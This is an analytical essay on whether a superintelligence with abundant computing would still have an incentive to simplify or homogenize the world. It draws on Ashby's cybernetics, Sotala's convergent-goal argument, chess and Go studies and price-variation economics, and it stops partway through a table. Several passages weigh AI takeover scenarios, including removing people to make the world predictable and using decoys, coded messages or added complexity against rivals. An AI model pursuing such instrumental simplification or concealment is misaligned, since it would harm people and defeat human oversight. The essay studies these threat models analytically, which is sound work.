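# Whether abundant predictive capacity removes the incentive to homogenize the world

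## The choice between predicting a complex world and simplifying it

A town that holds an open-air market every Saturday can deal with the weather in two ways. It can forecast the weather and keep awnings, heaters and gravel ready, or it can put a roof over the square and heat the space beneath, so that rain, frost and sunshine make little difference to the people there. Forecasting requires good information and different preparations for different weather. The roof takes a lot of steel and money, but once it is built, the town has little need to forecast.

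Anything that wants reliable results from a complicated world faces some version of the choice between predicting it and simplifying it. The choice comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence because some writers expect a very capable system to prefer simplifying. If people, forests and markets are hard to predict, such a system might make the world simpler so that less of it needs predicting. An obvious reply is that a superintelligence (a system far better than any human at nearly every kind of thinking) would have ample computing power to predict a complicated world, and so would have no need to simplify it. Whether this reply works depends on what prediction can and cannot achieve.

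### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) gives the standard treatment of regulation. A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes within a wanted range, such as a thermostat, a government or an AI system. A disturbance is an event in the environment that would push outcomes out of that range if the regulator did nothing. For an aircraft's autopilot, gusts of wind and passengers walking about the cabin are both disturbances.

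Ashby held that a good regulator keeps information about disturbances from getting through. If someone in an air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can still tell that the day is getting hotter, the air-conditioner is regulating poorly. He described two extreme ways to regulate. A tortoise has a shell, which makes many different blows and bites almost harmless. A fencer without armour watches the opponent, predicts each attack and parries it. If either defence works, the body's tissues end up in the same state as if nobody had attacked.

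A fencer depends on foresight, which means knowing about a disturbance before choosing how to respond to it. Feedback means correcting an error after it has begun to show. A laboratory water bath with a thermostat works by feedback, since the thermostat responds only once the water cools, not when a person walks up with a cold flask. Shivering can work either way, because it can be triggered by a drop in body temperature or by the sight of something cold.

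Ashby also showed that pure feedback can never be perfect. If the water stayed at exactly the right temperature, the thermostat would have nothing to respond to, so the better it controls the temperature, the less information it gets. In practice this is often fine, because small errors do little harm and provide the information needed to prevent large ones.

Variety is the number of distinct states a thing can take, or the logarithm of that number. Entropy is variety weighted by probability, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 still has two possible states, but its entropy is only about 0.08 bits. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

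Suppression is action that reduces the variety of the environment itself. Whether the market roof counts depends on where the environment begins, since the roof makes the air in the square less varied but leaves the clouds over the town as varied as before. Ashby noted that in a large system one can often draw the line between the source of the disturbances and the thing they disturb in several equally good places, so the label is not worth disputing. How much of the world loses its variety matters more for the question about AI. A shell changes nothing beyond the tortoise, while a roof changes a whole square, and a regulator with enough steel could roof the next square too.

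### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's central result quantifies the choice. He presented it as a game played on a table by two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). D picks a row. R sees the row and then picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome.

In a version with 12 disturbances and 3 responses, D sets the hand of a clock to any hour. R can then leave the hand alone, move it forward one hour, or move it forward two. The table shows where the hand ends up, with R's best choice in bold.

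| D sets the hand to | No push | Push of 1 hour | Push of 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| 2 | 2 | **3** | 4 |
| 3 | **3** | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | **6** |
| 5 | 5 | **6** | 7 |
| 6 | **6** | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | **9** |
| 8 | 8 | **9** | 10 |
| 9 | **9** | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | **12** |
| 11 | 11 | **12** | 1 |
| 12 | **12** | 1 | 2 |

R can reduce the twelve starting positions to four outcomes (3, 6, 9 and 12), but not to three. No column contains the same hour twice, so each push can produce a given hour from only one starting position. The three pushes together can produce that hour from at most three starting positions, so twelve starting positions need at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. In general, if a table has r rows and c columns, with no repeats within a column, R cannot reduce the number of outcomes below r/c.

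This is the law of requisite variety. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction, and the same relation holds for entropies:

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

If D picks all twelve hours equally often, the disturbances have an entropy of log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. R uses each of the three pushes equally often, so its pushes have an entropy of about 1.58 bits. The difference is 2 bits, exactly the entropy of four equally likely outcomes, so R does as well as possible.

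The proof of the entropy form is short and includes a term that the simple formula omits. D, R and E denote the disturbance, the response and the outcome, and H(R | D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once one knows the disturbance.

- The joint entropy of D and R comes out the same whichever one starts from: H(D) + H(R | D) = H(R) + H(D | R).
- For any fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes, so the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance: H(D | R) ≤ H(E | R).
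- Knowing the response can't make the outcome more uncertain on average: H(E | R) ≤ H(E).

Together these give H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R | D). When R follows a rule that assigns one response to each disturbance, the last term is zero and the simple formula holds. (A later result, the good regulator theorem, addresses how far such a rule amounts to a model of the world.) If R can't see the clock and picks pushes by rolling a die, H(R | D) equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and the lower bound on H(E) goes back up to H(D), even though R has as many responses as before.

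So R needs responses, and it needs to match them to the disturbances. In the clock game R already has perfect foresight, because D always moves first and R sees the move. Four outcomes remain even so. More computing would help R only if R could use it to find new ways of pushing the hand.

Now suppose that R wants the hand to finish at 12 every time. R can acquire twelve different pushes, from zero to eleven hours. Or R can jam the clock so that D can only set it to 10, 11 or 12, in which case the three pushes R already has are enough. The market town faces the same choice between adding responses and reducing disturbances, and a powerful AI system would face it on a larger scale.

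Experiments cannot refute Ashby's law, because it is a fact about how symbols can be arranged in a table. But its condition, that no outcome repeats within a column, does not always hold in the real world. Many different disturbances lead to the same result as one another, whatever the response, and Ashby allowed for this. If each outcome appears k times in every column, the minimum variety of outcomes, measured as a logarithm, falls by log k. With k = 2, the twelve disturbances and three responses would leave a minimum of two outcomes instead of four.

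*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopedia entry by F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, calls this effect buffering. Heylighen and Joslyn warn against a popular, stronger version of the law, which holds that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Their counterexample is a bacterium that gets by in quite a complicated environment, looking for food and avoiding poison, with only two actions: increasing or decreasing its random movement. The clock is therefore a demanding case, and a regulator in a less demanding environment might not need twelve responses or a jammed clock.

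Ashby also asked what a small regulator can do about a very large system, such as an economy or an ecosystem. He thought the difficulty came from the variety in the disturbances, which tends to grow with size, rather than from size itself. The options he listed included lowering the regulator's standards, making it more powerful, and discovering that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to because they depend on one another. If hard frost and thunderstorms never come on the same Saturday, the market needs no plan for both at once. Ashby called such a dependence a constraint, and he considered finding constraints the only hope for a regulator that can neither become more powerful nor lower its standards.

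Abundant computing should make constraints much easier to find. Finding a constraint leaves the world as varied as it was, and the regulator only learns that it was less varied than it looked. Suppression, by contrast, creates a constraint where none existed, and Ashby doesn't include it in his list for this case. He took the disturbances as given, which is reasonable for an organism much smaller than its surroundings but less so for a superintelligence.

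By the law, he wrote, Hitler's power to regulate Germany came to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that the future would have to test whether this was true. A ruler with one person's capacity has to leave most of the country's variety alone or reduce it. A ruler with a billion people's capacity would seem to be under much less pressure to make the country uniform. This is the intuition behind the reply about spare computing power, and the law partly supports it. Extra capacity can replace suppression, provided that it covers every step from detecting a disturbance to acting on it.

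### Steady outcomes, plain environments and chosen states

A regulator can hold an outcome steady, reduce the variety of the environment, or choose which state the environment is in, and can do any one of these without the others. The three are easy to confuse in arguments about simplification.

Ashby gives the example of a driver on a winding lane, who keeps turning the steering wheel so that the car's distance from the verge hardly changes. The driver holds an outcome steady without changing the lane, and this requires variety in the steering. A road-builder who straightens the lane instead reduces the variety of the environment, so that even a poor driver can keep off the verge. Homogenizing means continuing to reduce that variety until the parts of the world, or its successive states, are much alike.

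Choosing a system's state is different from simplifying it. Ashby separated regulation from control: a controller sets the target, and the regulator hits it despite disturbances. A perfect regulator gives the controller complete command of the outcome, but the target can be a changing sequence rather than a single fixed state. It can also be complex, as when a gardener lays out a plot with two hundred species.

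The garden also shows that a world can be predictable without being uniform. If the gardener's plan settles exactly what grows where, there is no uncertainty about the arrangement, so its entropy is zero in the sense used above, but the plants still differ from one another as much as ever. A controller that wants a predictable world therefore need not want a homogeneous one. Anyone who argues that a capable system would homogenize the world needs a further premise, for instance that uniform things are easier to keep predictable, or that varied things, especially people, tend not to stay where the plan puts them.

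### Von Neumann's division of the work

The best-known statement about when to predict and when to control goes back to John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." The wording is the physicist Freeman Dyson's. According to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, Dyson wrote it in his book *Infinite in All Directions*, describing from memory a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. The online article *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* changes the wording further, quoting von Neumann as saying "What we cannot predict, we shall control". There is still good reason to think the idea was his. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), he listed weather modification among the possible benefits of the first computer forecasts when he applied for funding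 to run them.

The reasoning behind the slogan is attractive. In a stable process, small differences shrink, so a slightly wrong measurement still gives a good forecast. In an unstable process, small differences grow, which ruins the forecast but also means that a small push can have a large effect. By this reasoning, control takes the least effort where prediction is worst, so every process can be either predicted or controlled.

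Chaos, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, complicates control. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described it in a 1963 paper on a simplified model of convection, six years after von Neumann's death. In a chaotic system, the effect of a deliberate push grows, but so do the effects of everything the controller failed to measure. To choose the right push, the controller has to forecast what would happen with it and without it.

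Von Neumann was aware of at least part of this. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he wrote that the main difficulty in altering the climate was predicting the effects in detail. He was optimistic that science would soon make this possible. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that no intelligence could ever make such predictions for some systems, because uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until it overwhelms the forecast. Prediction and control are therefore less independent than the slogan suggests, since controlling an unstable process requires some of the foresight that control was supposed to replace.

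Views on whether a system with vast computing power would simplify the world tend to fall into three groups. Sotala (2016) proposed in *Simplifying the environment* that simplification is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for pursuing almost any other goal, so a capable system would tend to make its surroundings more predictable whatever it ultimately wanted. A second view is that enough foresight makes simplification pointless, because a system that knows what is coming can prepare for it and leave the world as it is. A third is that feedback and steering (making small, repeated, well-timed pushes towards a wanted state) can replace both long-range prediction and simplification. A reply in the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that steering a chaotic system works only as long as the controller keeps intervening.

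## The view that a capable system would simplify its surroundings

Writers on AI risk have a standard list of convergent instrumental goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, compares such goals to fuel stops, which almost all drivers need at some point wherever they are going. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Sotala's 2016 post suggested adding a simpler environment.

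The argument starts from the premise that an environment is harder to predict the more interacting parts it has. Sotala wrote that Go is harder than chess because it offers more moves and because a single stone can change the whole game in ways that are hard to foresee. Prediction takes computing power, so a system needs less of it in a simpler environment. Spare computing power helps with nearly any goal, so a system with nearly any goal has a reason to simplify its environment. Sotala thought this new drive to simplify might be part of an older one, either the drive to think better or the drive to acquire resources.

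He added the condition that the world should become more predictable in a way that suits the system's goals. For example, a system that runs on a power grid has no reason to simplify the grid by switching it off.

Most of Sotala's examples come from human life. People construct buildings that keep indoor conditions steady, buy insurance and resist change. Programmers write layers of software that hide the details of the layers below. He also suggested that the drive to simplify could help people detect an AI system planning a takeover. If people made their own likely responses very hard to model, the system might have to remove that complexity first, and the attempt would reveal the plan.

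### Agents that stabilize their environments

The idea is older than the debate about superintelligence. The AI researcher Kristian Hammond studied how programs plan and learn, activities that are only worthwhile in a fairly stable world. In *Learning and Enforcement*, Hammond (1990) observed that people have imposed much of the world's apparently natural regularity to make planning and learning easier. In *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, Hammond and Converse (1991) argued that an agent that stays in one world for a long time can do the same, creating and maintaining regularities as well as discovering existing ones.

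With a third author, J. W. Grass, they went on to write *The stabilization of environments* (1995). Sotala quotes their six kinds of stability:

| What the agent keeps stable | Example |
|---|---|
| Location | Drinking glasses go back to the same place after every wash |
| Schedule | Dinner is at the same time every day, so other plans can fit around it |
| Supply of resources | The agent keeps enough in stock that it need not check before starting a familiar plan |
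| Goals pursued together | People in apartment buildings check their mail on the way in |
| Choice of plan | A traveller books similar flights for every conference, without looking at the programme |
| Cues | A paper that needs reviewing goes on the desk the night before |

These measures are modest. The fourth and fifth mostly regulate the agent's own habits and leave the rest of the world unchanged. Hammond also recognized that optimizing for stability involves trade-offs in planning and learning.

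*Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) points out that a hospital could in principle do without sterile conditions if it monitored every patient constantly and treated infections once they became severe. Hospitals try to prevent infections instead. Because nobody can see whether a surface is sterile, the staff follow rules that don't require them to look. A tongue depressor counts as clean if it is still in its paper and dirty if it is in the bin, and cleaners disinfect every surface periodically, however contaminated it is. The staff would still wash their hands if the hospital had no patients for a while. These rules waste some soap and disinfectant, but they greatly reduce the work of finding out what is contaminated.

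Agre and Horswill also wrote a program, Toast, that cooks breakfast in a simulated kitchen. Toast makes no plans and keeps no memory of what it has done. At each step it picks some food that is already cooking, looks up the action that takes the food to its next stage, and performs it, cleaning a tool first if necessary. An egg goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, with only one action available at each stage. Ten eggs have 4¹⁰ joint states, more than a million, but the program can cook each egg separately, so it needs only the three actions for one egg. One version also uses a convention that eggs in use stay on the counter or in the pan while idle eggs stay in the refrigerator, so Toast can tell which eggs to work on by looking.

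There is an exact condition for when an agent can ignore detail like this. Let s′ be the full state of the world and π the simplification that turns it into a simpler state. Let a′ be an action in the full world and a the matching action in the simplified one. The simplification is safe if, for every state and every simplified action,

π(a′(s′)) = a(π(s′))

A simple description is accurate only if acting and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then acting. A cook can think of "an egg" without caring which one, as long as all the eggs behave alike. If one egg is rotten, the condition fails. The cook can keep track of it or throw it out, and throwing it out makes the simple description accurate again. The strongest argument for simplifying the world is that an agent with a simple model can sometimes make the model accurate by changing the world.

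### Kirsh's analysis of redesigned tasks

In *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* (1996), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh gives a more general account that covers animals as well as people. He represents a task as a directed graph, in which points are states and the arrows joining them are actions. Each action is rated by its time, energy, steps or reliability. For a bird building a nest, a state includes the half-built nest and the sticks within reach, and fetching a stick leads to a new state. Performing the task means finding a path from the starting state to one that counts as success.

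Ordinary actions move the creature along the graph. Kirsh was interested in actions that change the graph itself:

- **Just Say No.** The creature refuses hard starting points. A beaver that finds a stream too difficult to dam looks for another.
- **Routine Maintenance.** The creature makes awkward states less likely to arise, as squirrels do when they clear rotting vegetation from their burrows.
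- **Scouting Ahead.** The creature learns more about the consequences of its actions. In Kirsh's example, a lion attacking a herd with only its prior beliefs to go on can expect a payoff of 4.5. If it first climbs a hill to look, it can expect 5, so the climb is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.5.
- **Tools.** The creature gains new actions. New Caledonian crows make hooks from twigs to get insects out of holes.

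Of these, Routine Maintenance is the closest to what Sotala had in mind. A beaver that walks away leaves the difficult stream unchanged. A scouting lion uses foresight. A crow with a hook has more responses, and having more responses is the other remedy in Ashby's clock game. Kirsh's reasons for redesigning a task therefore support prediction and new abilities as well as simplification.

His most general argument concerns the division of effort. Suppose a lizard has T hours to divide between foraging and hiding. If it forages for t hours, its total payoff is F(t) + H(T − t), where F is the payoff from foraging and H the payoff from hiding. When another minute of foraging would bring more than another minute of hiding, the lizard should forage more. It does best where the two are equal:

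F′(t) = H′(T − t)

Kirsh's "super optimality" principle is that a creature already dividing its time optimally among its strategies can do better only if the payoff from one of them rises. It can raise a payoff by moving to a better habitat or improving the one it has.

This seems to apply strongly to a superintelligence, which would presumably soon use its time about as well as possible. But Kirsh assumed that the creature could not change its body or its strategies, because he thought such adaptation took generations. An AI system could add processors or improve its software. Either would raise its payoffs without changing its surroundings, so the principle no longer implies that the environment is the thing to improve.

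Kirsh also warned that an improvement for one task can do harm elsewhere. For example, a stone left in a convenient place for cracking nuts may alert predators.

Some changes leave the graph as it was and only reduce the mental work, which Kirsh calls making the task more "cognitively congenial". He reports that people asked to count 30 mixed coins without touching or pointing at them got the total wrong more than half the time. The error rate fell to about 35% when they could point and about 20% when they could move the coins. In a pilot study, people looking for the longest of twenty sticks took over 55% more time and made over three times as many errors when they could not point at or handle the sticks. These gains are large, but they come from relieving human memory and attention.

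### Weaknesses in the argument

Sotala did use machines in one of his examples, suggesting that game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, give up points to reach positions that are easier to compute. When a commenter asked whether anyone had observed this, he replied that people had explained AlphaGo's narrow wins this way, but that he had no source he could cite formally. Narrow wins would be weak evidence anyway, because AlphaGo's training rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by ten.

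The same commenter thought that plain risk aversion could explain insurance and the preference for the status quo. Someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of losing $90,000 has an expected loss of $900. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same to this person, full cover is worth buying at any price up to about $2,276. The calculation is easy, and a faster computer would give the same answer. Insurance steadies the policyholder's wealth without making fires or burglaries rarer, so it leaves the environment as varied as before. The commenter allowed that extra predictability could be a side benefit, and Sotala conceded that these were good points.

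The commenter also suggested that conventions and habits reduce overheads, so the supposed drive to simplify might just be part of a general drive for efficiency. Sotala had said something similar when he placed the drive to simplify under the drives for better thinking and more resources. A system that simplifies for efficiency will stop when further simplification would use more resources than it saves.

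Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) makes the related point, about convergent goals in general, that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most people would rather spend their time on something else. A simpler world might likewise be convenient to have but not worth working for.

Often a system can simplify its picture of the world without changing the world. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and Correa (2021) propose that people do this routinely. In their account, planning involves two nested searches. The outer one chooses which details of a situation to represent, and the inner one looks for a plan using only those details. A walker planning a route, for example, can ignore most of a forest without clearing it. As in the example of Toast's kitchen, this works only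 if the omitted details don't affect the result. When they don't, the walker gets a simpler planning problem with almost no effort.

Sotala himself raised what may be the most serious difficulty. Much of the present world is relatively well understood, and an AI system could draw on the research that people have already done. Destructive action would replace familiar dynamics with ones that nobody has studied as much. Knowing how a forest behaves is of limited use in predicting what will happen to the soil, rivers and local weather once the trees are gone. A world can therefore have fewer parts and still be harder to predict, at least until the system has studied it. (He also allowed that a system facing opponents might prefer to keep things complicated.)

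Sotala also noted that people often simplify by adding structure, such as houses and insurance contracts. A heated house has a steadier temperature than the field it stands in, but a town of houses contains many more kinds of things than the field did. So even if a capable system wanted predictable surroundings, it might get them by building things rather than making the world uniform.

### Later versions

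A different argument in Gallow gives some support to a preference for predictability. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. One of Gallow's conclusions is that, compared with an agent equally likely to choose any option, this agent leans towards choices that leave less up to chance.

For example, suppose the agent has three options. The first leads to a known outcome. Each of the other two leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and all five outcomes are different. If the values the agent places on the outcomes are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the first option is best about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if all three options were of the same kind. Averaging over two outcomes pulls the value of a gamble towards the middle, so the certain outcome is more often the best of the three and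 also more often the worst.

Gallow's agent is ideally rational, so the bias comes from the agent's ignorance rather than a shortage of computing power. If the agent knew in advance how each gamble would turn out, all three options would have known outcomes and the bias would disappear. More foresight would therefore weaken this reason for simplifying wherever more knowledge can remove the uncertainty.

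The bias also gives little reason to expect drastic action. Removing people might make the world more predictable afterwards, but a system planning to do so would have to deal with their reactions, which could be much harder to predict than their ordinary behaviour. Gallow concludes that this bias and the others in the paper at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

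In *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024), a paper on automated planning, an observer modifies an environment in advance to constrain what another agent will do there. The best redesign optimizes a chosen measure while removing as few actions as possible. An observer who follows this rule simplifies the environment only where that improves the measure, and has no reason to make all of it uniform.

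Training can also directly produce a preference for predictable surroundings. AIhub describes SMiRL, an agent that avoids unusual states and so learned to keep Tetris boards from filling up. But simplification might hold a system back if, as *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues, a superintelligence needs exposure to complexity to become more intelligent.

### The assumption that computing is scarce

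Some reasons for stabilizing an environment are unrelated to computing. Squirrels store nuts because food is hard to find in winter, and a more intelligent squirrel would still need that food. Another reason is limited experience. Kirsh argued that maintaining an environment helps because skilled agents do best in familiar cases, and maintenance makes unfamiliar ones less common. More computing power might let a system practise in simulation, but only if it already knew enough about the world to simulate it well.

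Sotala's own argument, however, depends on computing being scarce. He says a simpler environment is worth having because a system can navigate it with fewer computational resources. A system with vast computing power could always use a little more, so it would still have some reason to simplify, but not necessarily a strong one. People count coins more accurately when they can move them because this helps them keep track of which ones they have counted. A camera and a simple program can count thirty coins wherever they lie, and would gain almost nothing from having them arranged in rows first.

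## The view that enough foresight makes simplification pointless

The view that enough foresight makes simplification pointless holds that a system that can predict complicated things well enough can leave them complicated, just as a camera that can count scattered coins doesn't need them arranged in rows. Spare computing power is only part of the case for this view. Complexity can also give a capable system an advantage over its rivals, and a system that can predict changes can sometimes gain more from a changeable world than from a steady one.

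### Cheap computing

Suppose that simplifying something would cost an agent S and save it N units of computing, each costing c. If saving computing is the only reason to simplify, the agent should do it only when

cN > S

A warehouse, for example, might spend £100,000 to rearrange its shelves into a regular grid so that planning routes takes less computing. If the old layout would use £200,000 of extra computing over the years, the grid is worth the money. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, the grid saves only £200, and the owner should leave the shelves alone.

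This assumes that N and S stay the same, but they may change. If the eggs in Toast's kitchen affected one another, so that the program had to track their joint states, each extra egg would multiply the number of states by four. If computing then became a thousand times cheaper, the same budget would cover only about five more eggs. A system with more computing might also take on harder problems, or find ways to simplify that use fewer resources. The incentive to simplify therefore depends on how the resources needed for prediction change relative to those needed for suppression.

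Board games offer some evidence on whether better calculators tolerate more complexity. Sotala guessed that game-playing programs simplify their positions. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 games between top chess programs. They represented each position as a network of pieces and empty squares, linked by attacks, defences and control of squares. Their measure of "tension" is the network's largest eigenvalue, which is roughly the factor by which the number of paths through the network grows with each extra step. If every point in the network had exactly three links, the tension would be 3.

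Tension peaked higher in the grandmasters' games than in the programs' games, but those peaks came mostly from memorized openings. Once the grandmasters had to think for themselves, they tended to simplify, while the programs kept the tension up for longer. Total tension over a game also rose with the amount of computation a program did and with human players' ratings and thinking time. This is what one would expect if abundant computing power weakens the incentive to simplify.

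*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) seems to point the other way. It reports that experts reduce the complexity they face as the game goes on, while beginners face a lot of it throughout. But it measures a player's uncertainty in choosing a move. An expert could keep many pieces in contact and still see only a few sensible moves, so the two findings may be compatible.

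The pattern is less clear in Go. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) applied a similar measure and found that tension falls as human players improve. Random play produces more tension than professional play. Much of the complexity in a beginner's game comes from messy local fights, which a better player has good reason to avoid.

Among professional Go players, however, tension has risen. It was fairly flat from 1980 to 2007, started to climb after 2008 as Go programs improved, peaked in the years after AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, and then settled above its old level. The players had trained with programs that leave more of the board unsettled, and they seem to have learned to do the same without their brains becoming any faster. Their error rates still climb as fights accumulate, while those of the programs seem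 to stay low. So better prediction can make a player more willing to leave things complicated, but it doesn't make the player prefer complexity for its own sake. In chess, both humans and programs simplify once they have a winning position.

### Complexity as an advantage over rivals

Sotala himself named an exception to the drive to simplify. Go players who are losing sometimes complicate the game on purpose, hoping to confuse the opponent or get lucky. Sotala wrote that an AI system that thought it could handle complexity better than its competitors would have an incentive to maintain or even increase that complexity.

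A losing player has little to lose from extra chance, and so has a reason to complicate the game even if both players handle complications equally well. A player who handles them better has a reason to want them even when the game is level. Suppose the weaker player makes a mistake in 5% of difficult positions and the stronger player in 0.1%. After ten difficult positions, the weaker player still has a 60% chance of having made no mistake. After sixty, the chance is under 5% for the weaker player and about 94% for the stronger one.

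In terms of Ashby's clock game, an agent with rivals is both the regulator of its own affairs and a source of disturbances in theirs. If the clock had 24 positions instead of twelve, a rival with three pushes could not reduce the outcomes below eight. The agent therefore gains from adding variety that it can handle but its rivals can't.

Chess programs that start with a handicap show how large this advantage can be. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match between the Leela chess program and 19 strong human players. Leela began 31 of the games without one of its rooks. Masters had long regarded an extra rook as enough to win a slow game, but Leela won 18 of the 31, drew 8 and lost 5. According to the project's account, it kept the board "so chaotic that humans eventually overlook something". In the five games they won, the humans simplified into winning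 endgames.

The humans did much better when they had longer to think. At this handicap, the program's results corresponded to a rating of 2321 in Jerusalem and 2909 in blitz games, which last a few minutes. Most of this gap would be expected between fast and slow chess even without the handicap, but the project's members think the handicap widens it. The stronger side's advantage comes from the difference in ability, so it shrinks if the weaker side gains computing power or time.

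Some versions of Leela let the user set the expected difference in strength between the players. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler gives the example of setting the opponent at 400 rating points weaker, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 91% of the points. Leela then looks for sharper play, to a degree that depends on the gap.

Quiet play is sometimes a better way than sharp play to make a game difficult for an opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports on blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the time limits, and only one of them, Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. Leela often aimed for closed positions, where opponents struggled to find a way through without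 giving back material. Closed positions can be quite static, but they can serve the stronger side as well as chaotic ones if the opponent handles them badly.

Military planners have had a similar idea. *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) describes a plan at the Pentagon's research agency to replace a few elaborate weapons systems with many cheaper ones that commanders can combine in different ways. Four fighter jets facing four enemy jets might send four inexpensive drones ahead of them, each with different weapons or sensors, so the enemy has more to work out. The stated goal was to turn complexity into an "asymmetric advantage".

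The planners' own side has to cope with the complexity too. In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) argue that commanders would need automated control systems to use such a force fully, while an enemy would need a wider variety of countermeasures. This is close to Ashby's law, with machines supplying the extra capacity on one side only. Clark, Patt and Schramm called the benefits "largely theoretical" before running war games to begin testing them.

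The advantage lasts only while there are rivals to confuse, and a system that is comfortably ahead of them may prefer to simplify, as chess players do. Sotala also thought the world was already so complicated that even a superintelligence would struggle to make a takeover plan work reliably. It might want to complicate only the parts of the plan that an opponent could otherwise predict.

A system could also make the world more complex for its rivals without preserving what is already there. The commenter on Sotala's post gave encryption, buried treasure and squid ink as examples of making an environment harder for adversaries to understand. A system could fill the world with decoys and coded messages and still cut down its forests.

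### Profiting from variation

In 1961 the economist Walter Oi published a result that gives a capable agent a reason to welcome variation even when it has no rivals to confuse. He showed that a firm too small to affect the market price earns more on average from a varying price than from a steady price with the same average, provided it sees the price before deciding how much to produce.

Suppose it costs a firm q²/2 to produce q units. At price p, its profit is pq − q²/2. This is greatest when q = p, which gives a profit of p²/2. The table compares a steady price of 10 with a price that is equally likely to be 5 or 15.

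| | Profit at price 5 | Profit at price 10 | Profit at price 15 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady price | – | 50 | – | 50 |
| Varying price, output chosen after seeing it | 12.5 | – | 112.5 | 62.5 |
| Varying price, output fixed beforehand at 10 | 0 | – | 100 | 50 |

The firm in the last row has no foresight, so it chooses the output that suits the average price. It earns nothing half the time and 100 the other half, which averages out at exactly what a steady price would bring. Foresight adds 12.5, because the firm can produce less when the price is low and more when it is high. (Being able to set the price would add more still.)

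The extra profit comes from the shape of the profit curve. If the firm keeps its output at 10, its profit is 10p − 50, a straight line, so equal rises and falls in price change profit by the same amount. Each other fixed output gives a different straight line. A firm that sees the price first can choose the output whose line is highest at that price. Taking the highest line at each price gives a convex curve, which never rises above the straight segment joining any two of its points. The average of the profits at two prices is therefore at least as large as the profit at the average price.

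This firm's average profit is half of (mean price² + variance of the price). The variance is 25, so variation adds 12.5 to the average profit. Stabilizing the price would reduce the variance to zero and make the firm's foresight worthless. This reverses the usual reason for simplifying, because an agent that predicts well may earn less when the world becomes easier to predict.

This argument depends on the distinction between unstable and uncertain prices that Shalit, Schmitz and Zilberman (1982) draw in *Uncertainty, Instability, and the Competitive Firm*. A price is unstable if it changes, but uncertain only if the firm has to decide before learning what it will be. A firm can remove its own uncertainty by gathering information, even though the price keeps changing. In the example, the firm produces 10 units on average with or without foresight, and the whole gain comes from producing them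 at better times. Shalit and colleagues found that with other cost curves, foresight can raise or lower average output.

Economist Writing Every Day's *Uncertainty Increases Profits?*, a plain account of Oi's argument, adds that a firm that chooses its output in advance might still earn more than it would at a steady price. This is wrong for the kind of firm Oi considered, because once output is fixed, average profit depends only on the average price, and price variation doesn't raise it.

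*Variability and average profits* (Friberg and Martensen, 2000) extends the result to input prices and to firms large enough to influence the market, though large firms' profits are usually less convex. The case of large firms matters here because a superintelligence is unlikely to be a small participant in the economy.

### Where variation stops paying

Samuelson (1972), in *The Consumer Does Benefit from Feasible Price Stability*, argued that deliberately destabilizing prices cannot make both producers and consumers better off. He headed part of his argument "No perpetual motion machine of the third kind in economics". He was objecting to a conclusion that might seem to follow from Oi's result and an earlier one by the economist Frederick Waugh, who held that consumers, too, do better with varying prices than with a price fixed at the average, since they can buy more when prices are low.

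Extending the price example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the firm stands for a whole industry of small firms, and buyers want 20 − p units at price p. At a price of 10, the industry makes 10 units and buyers take them all. Now suppose a scheme holds the price at 15 for one period and 5 for the next. In the first period the industry makes 15 units but buyers want only 5, so the scheme has to buy and store the other 10. In the second period the industry makes 5 units and buyers want 15, so the scheme sells its stock for 50, having paid 150 for it.

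| Totals over two periods | Price steady at 10 | Price of 15, then 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's profit | 100 | 125 |
| Buyers' gain (what they would have paid, less what they did pay) | 100 | 125 |
| Scheme's profit | 0 | −100 |
| Everyone together | 200 | 150 |

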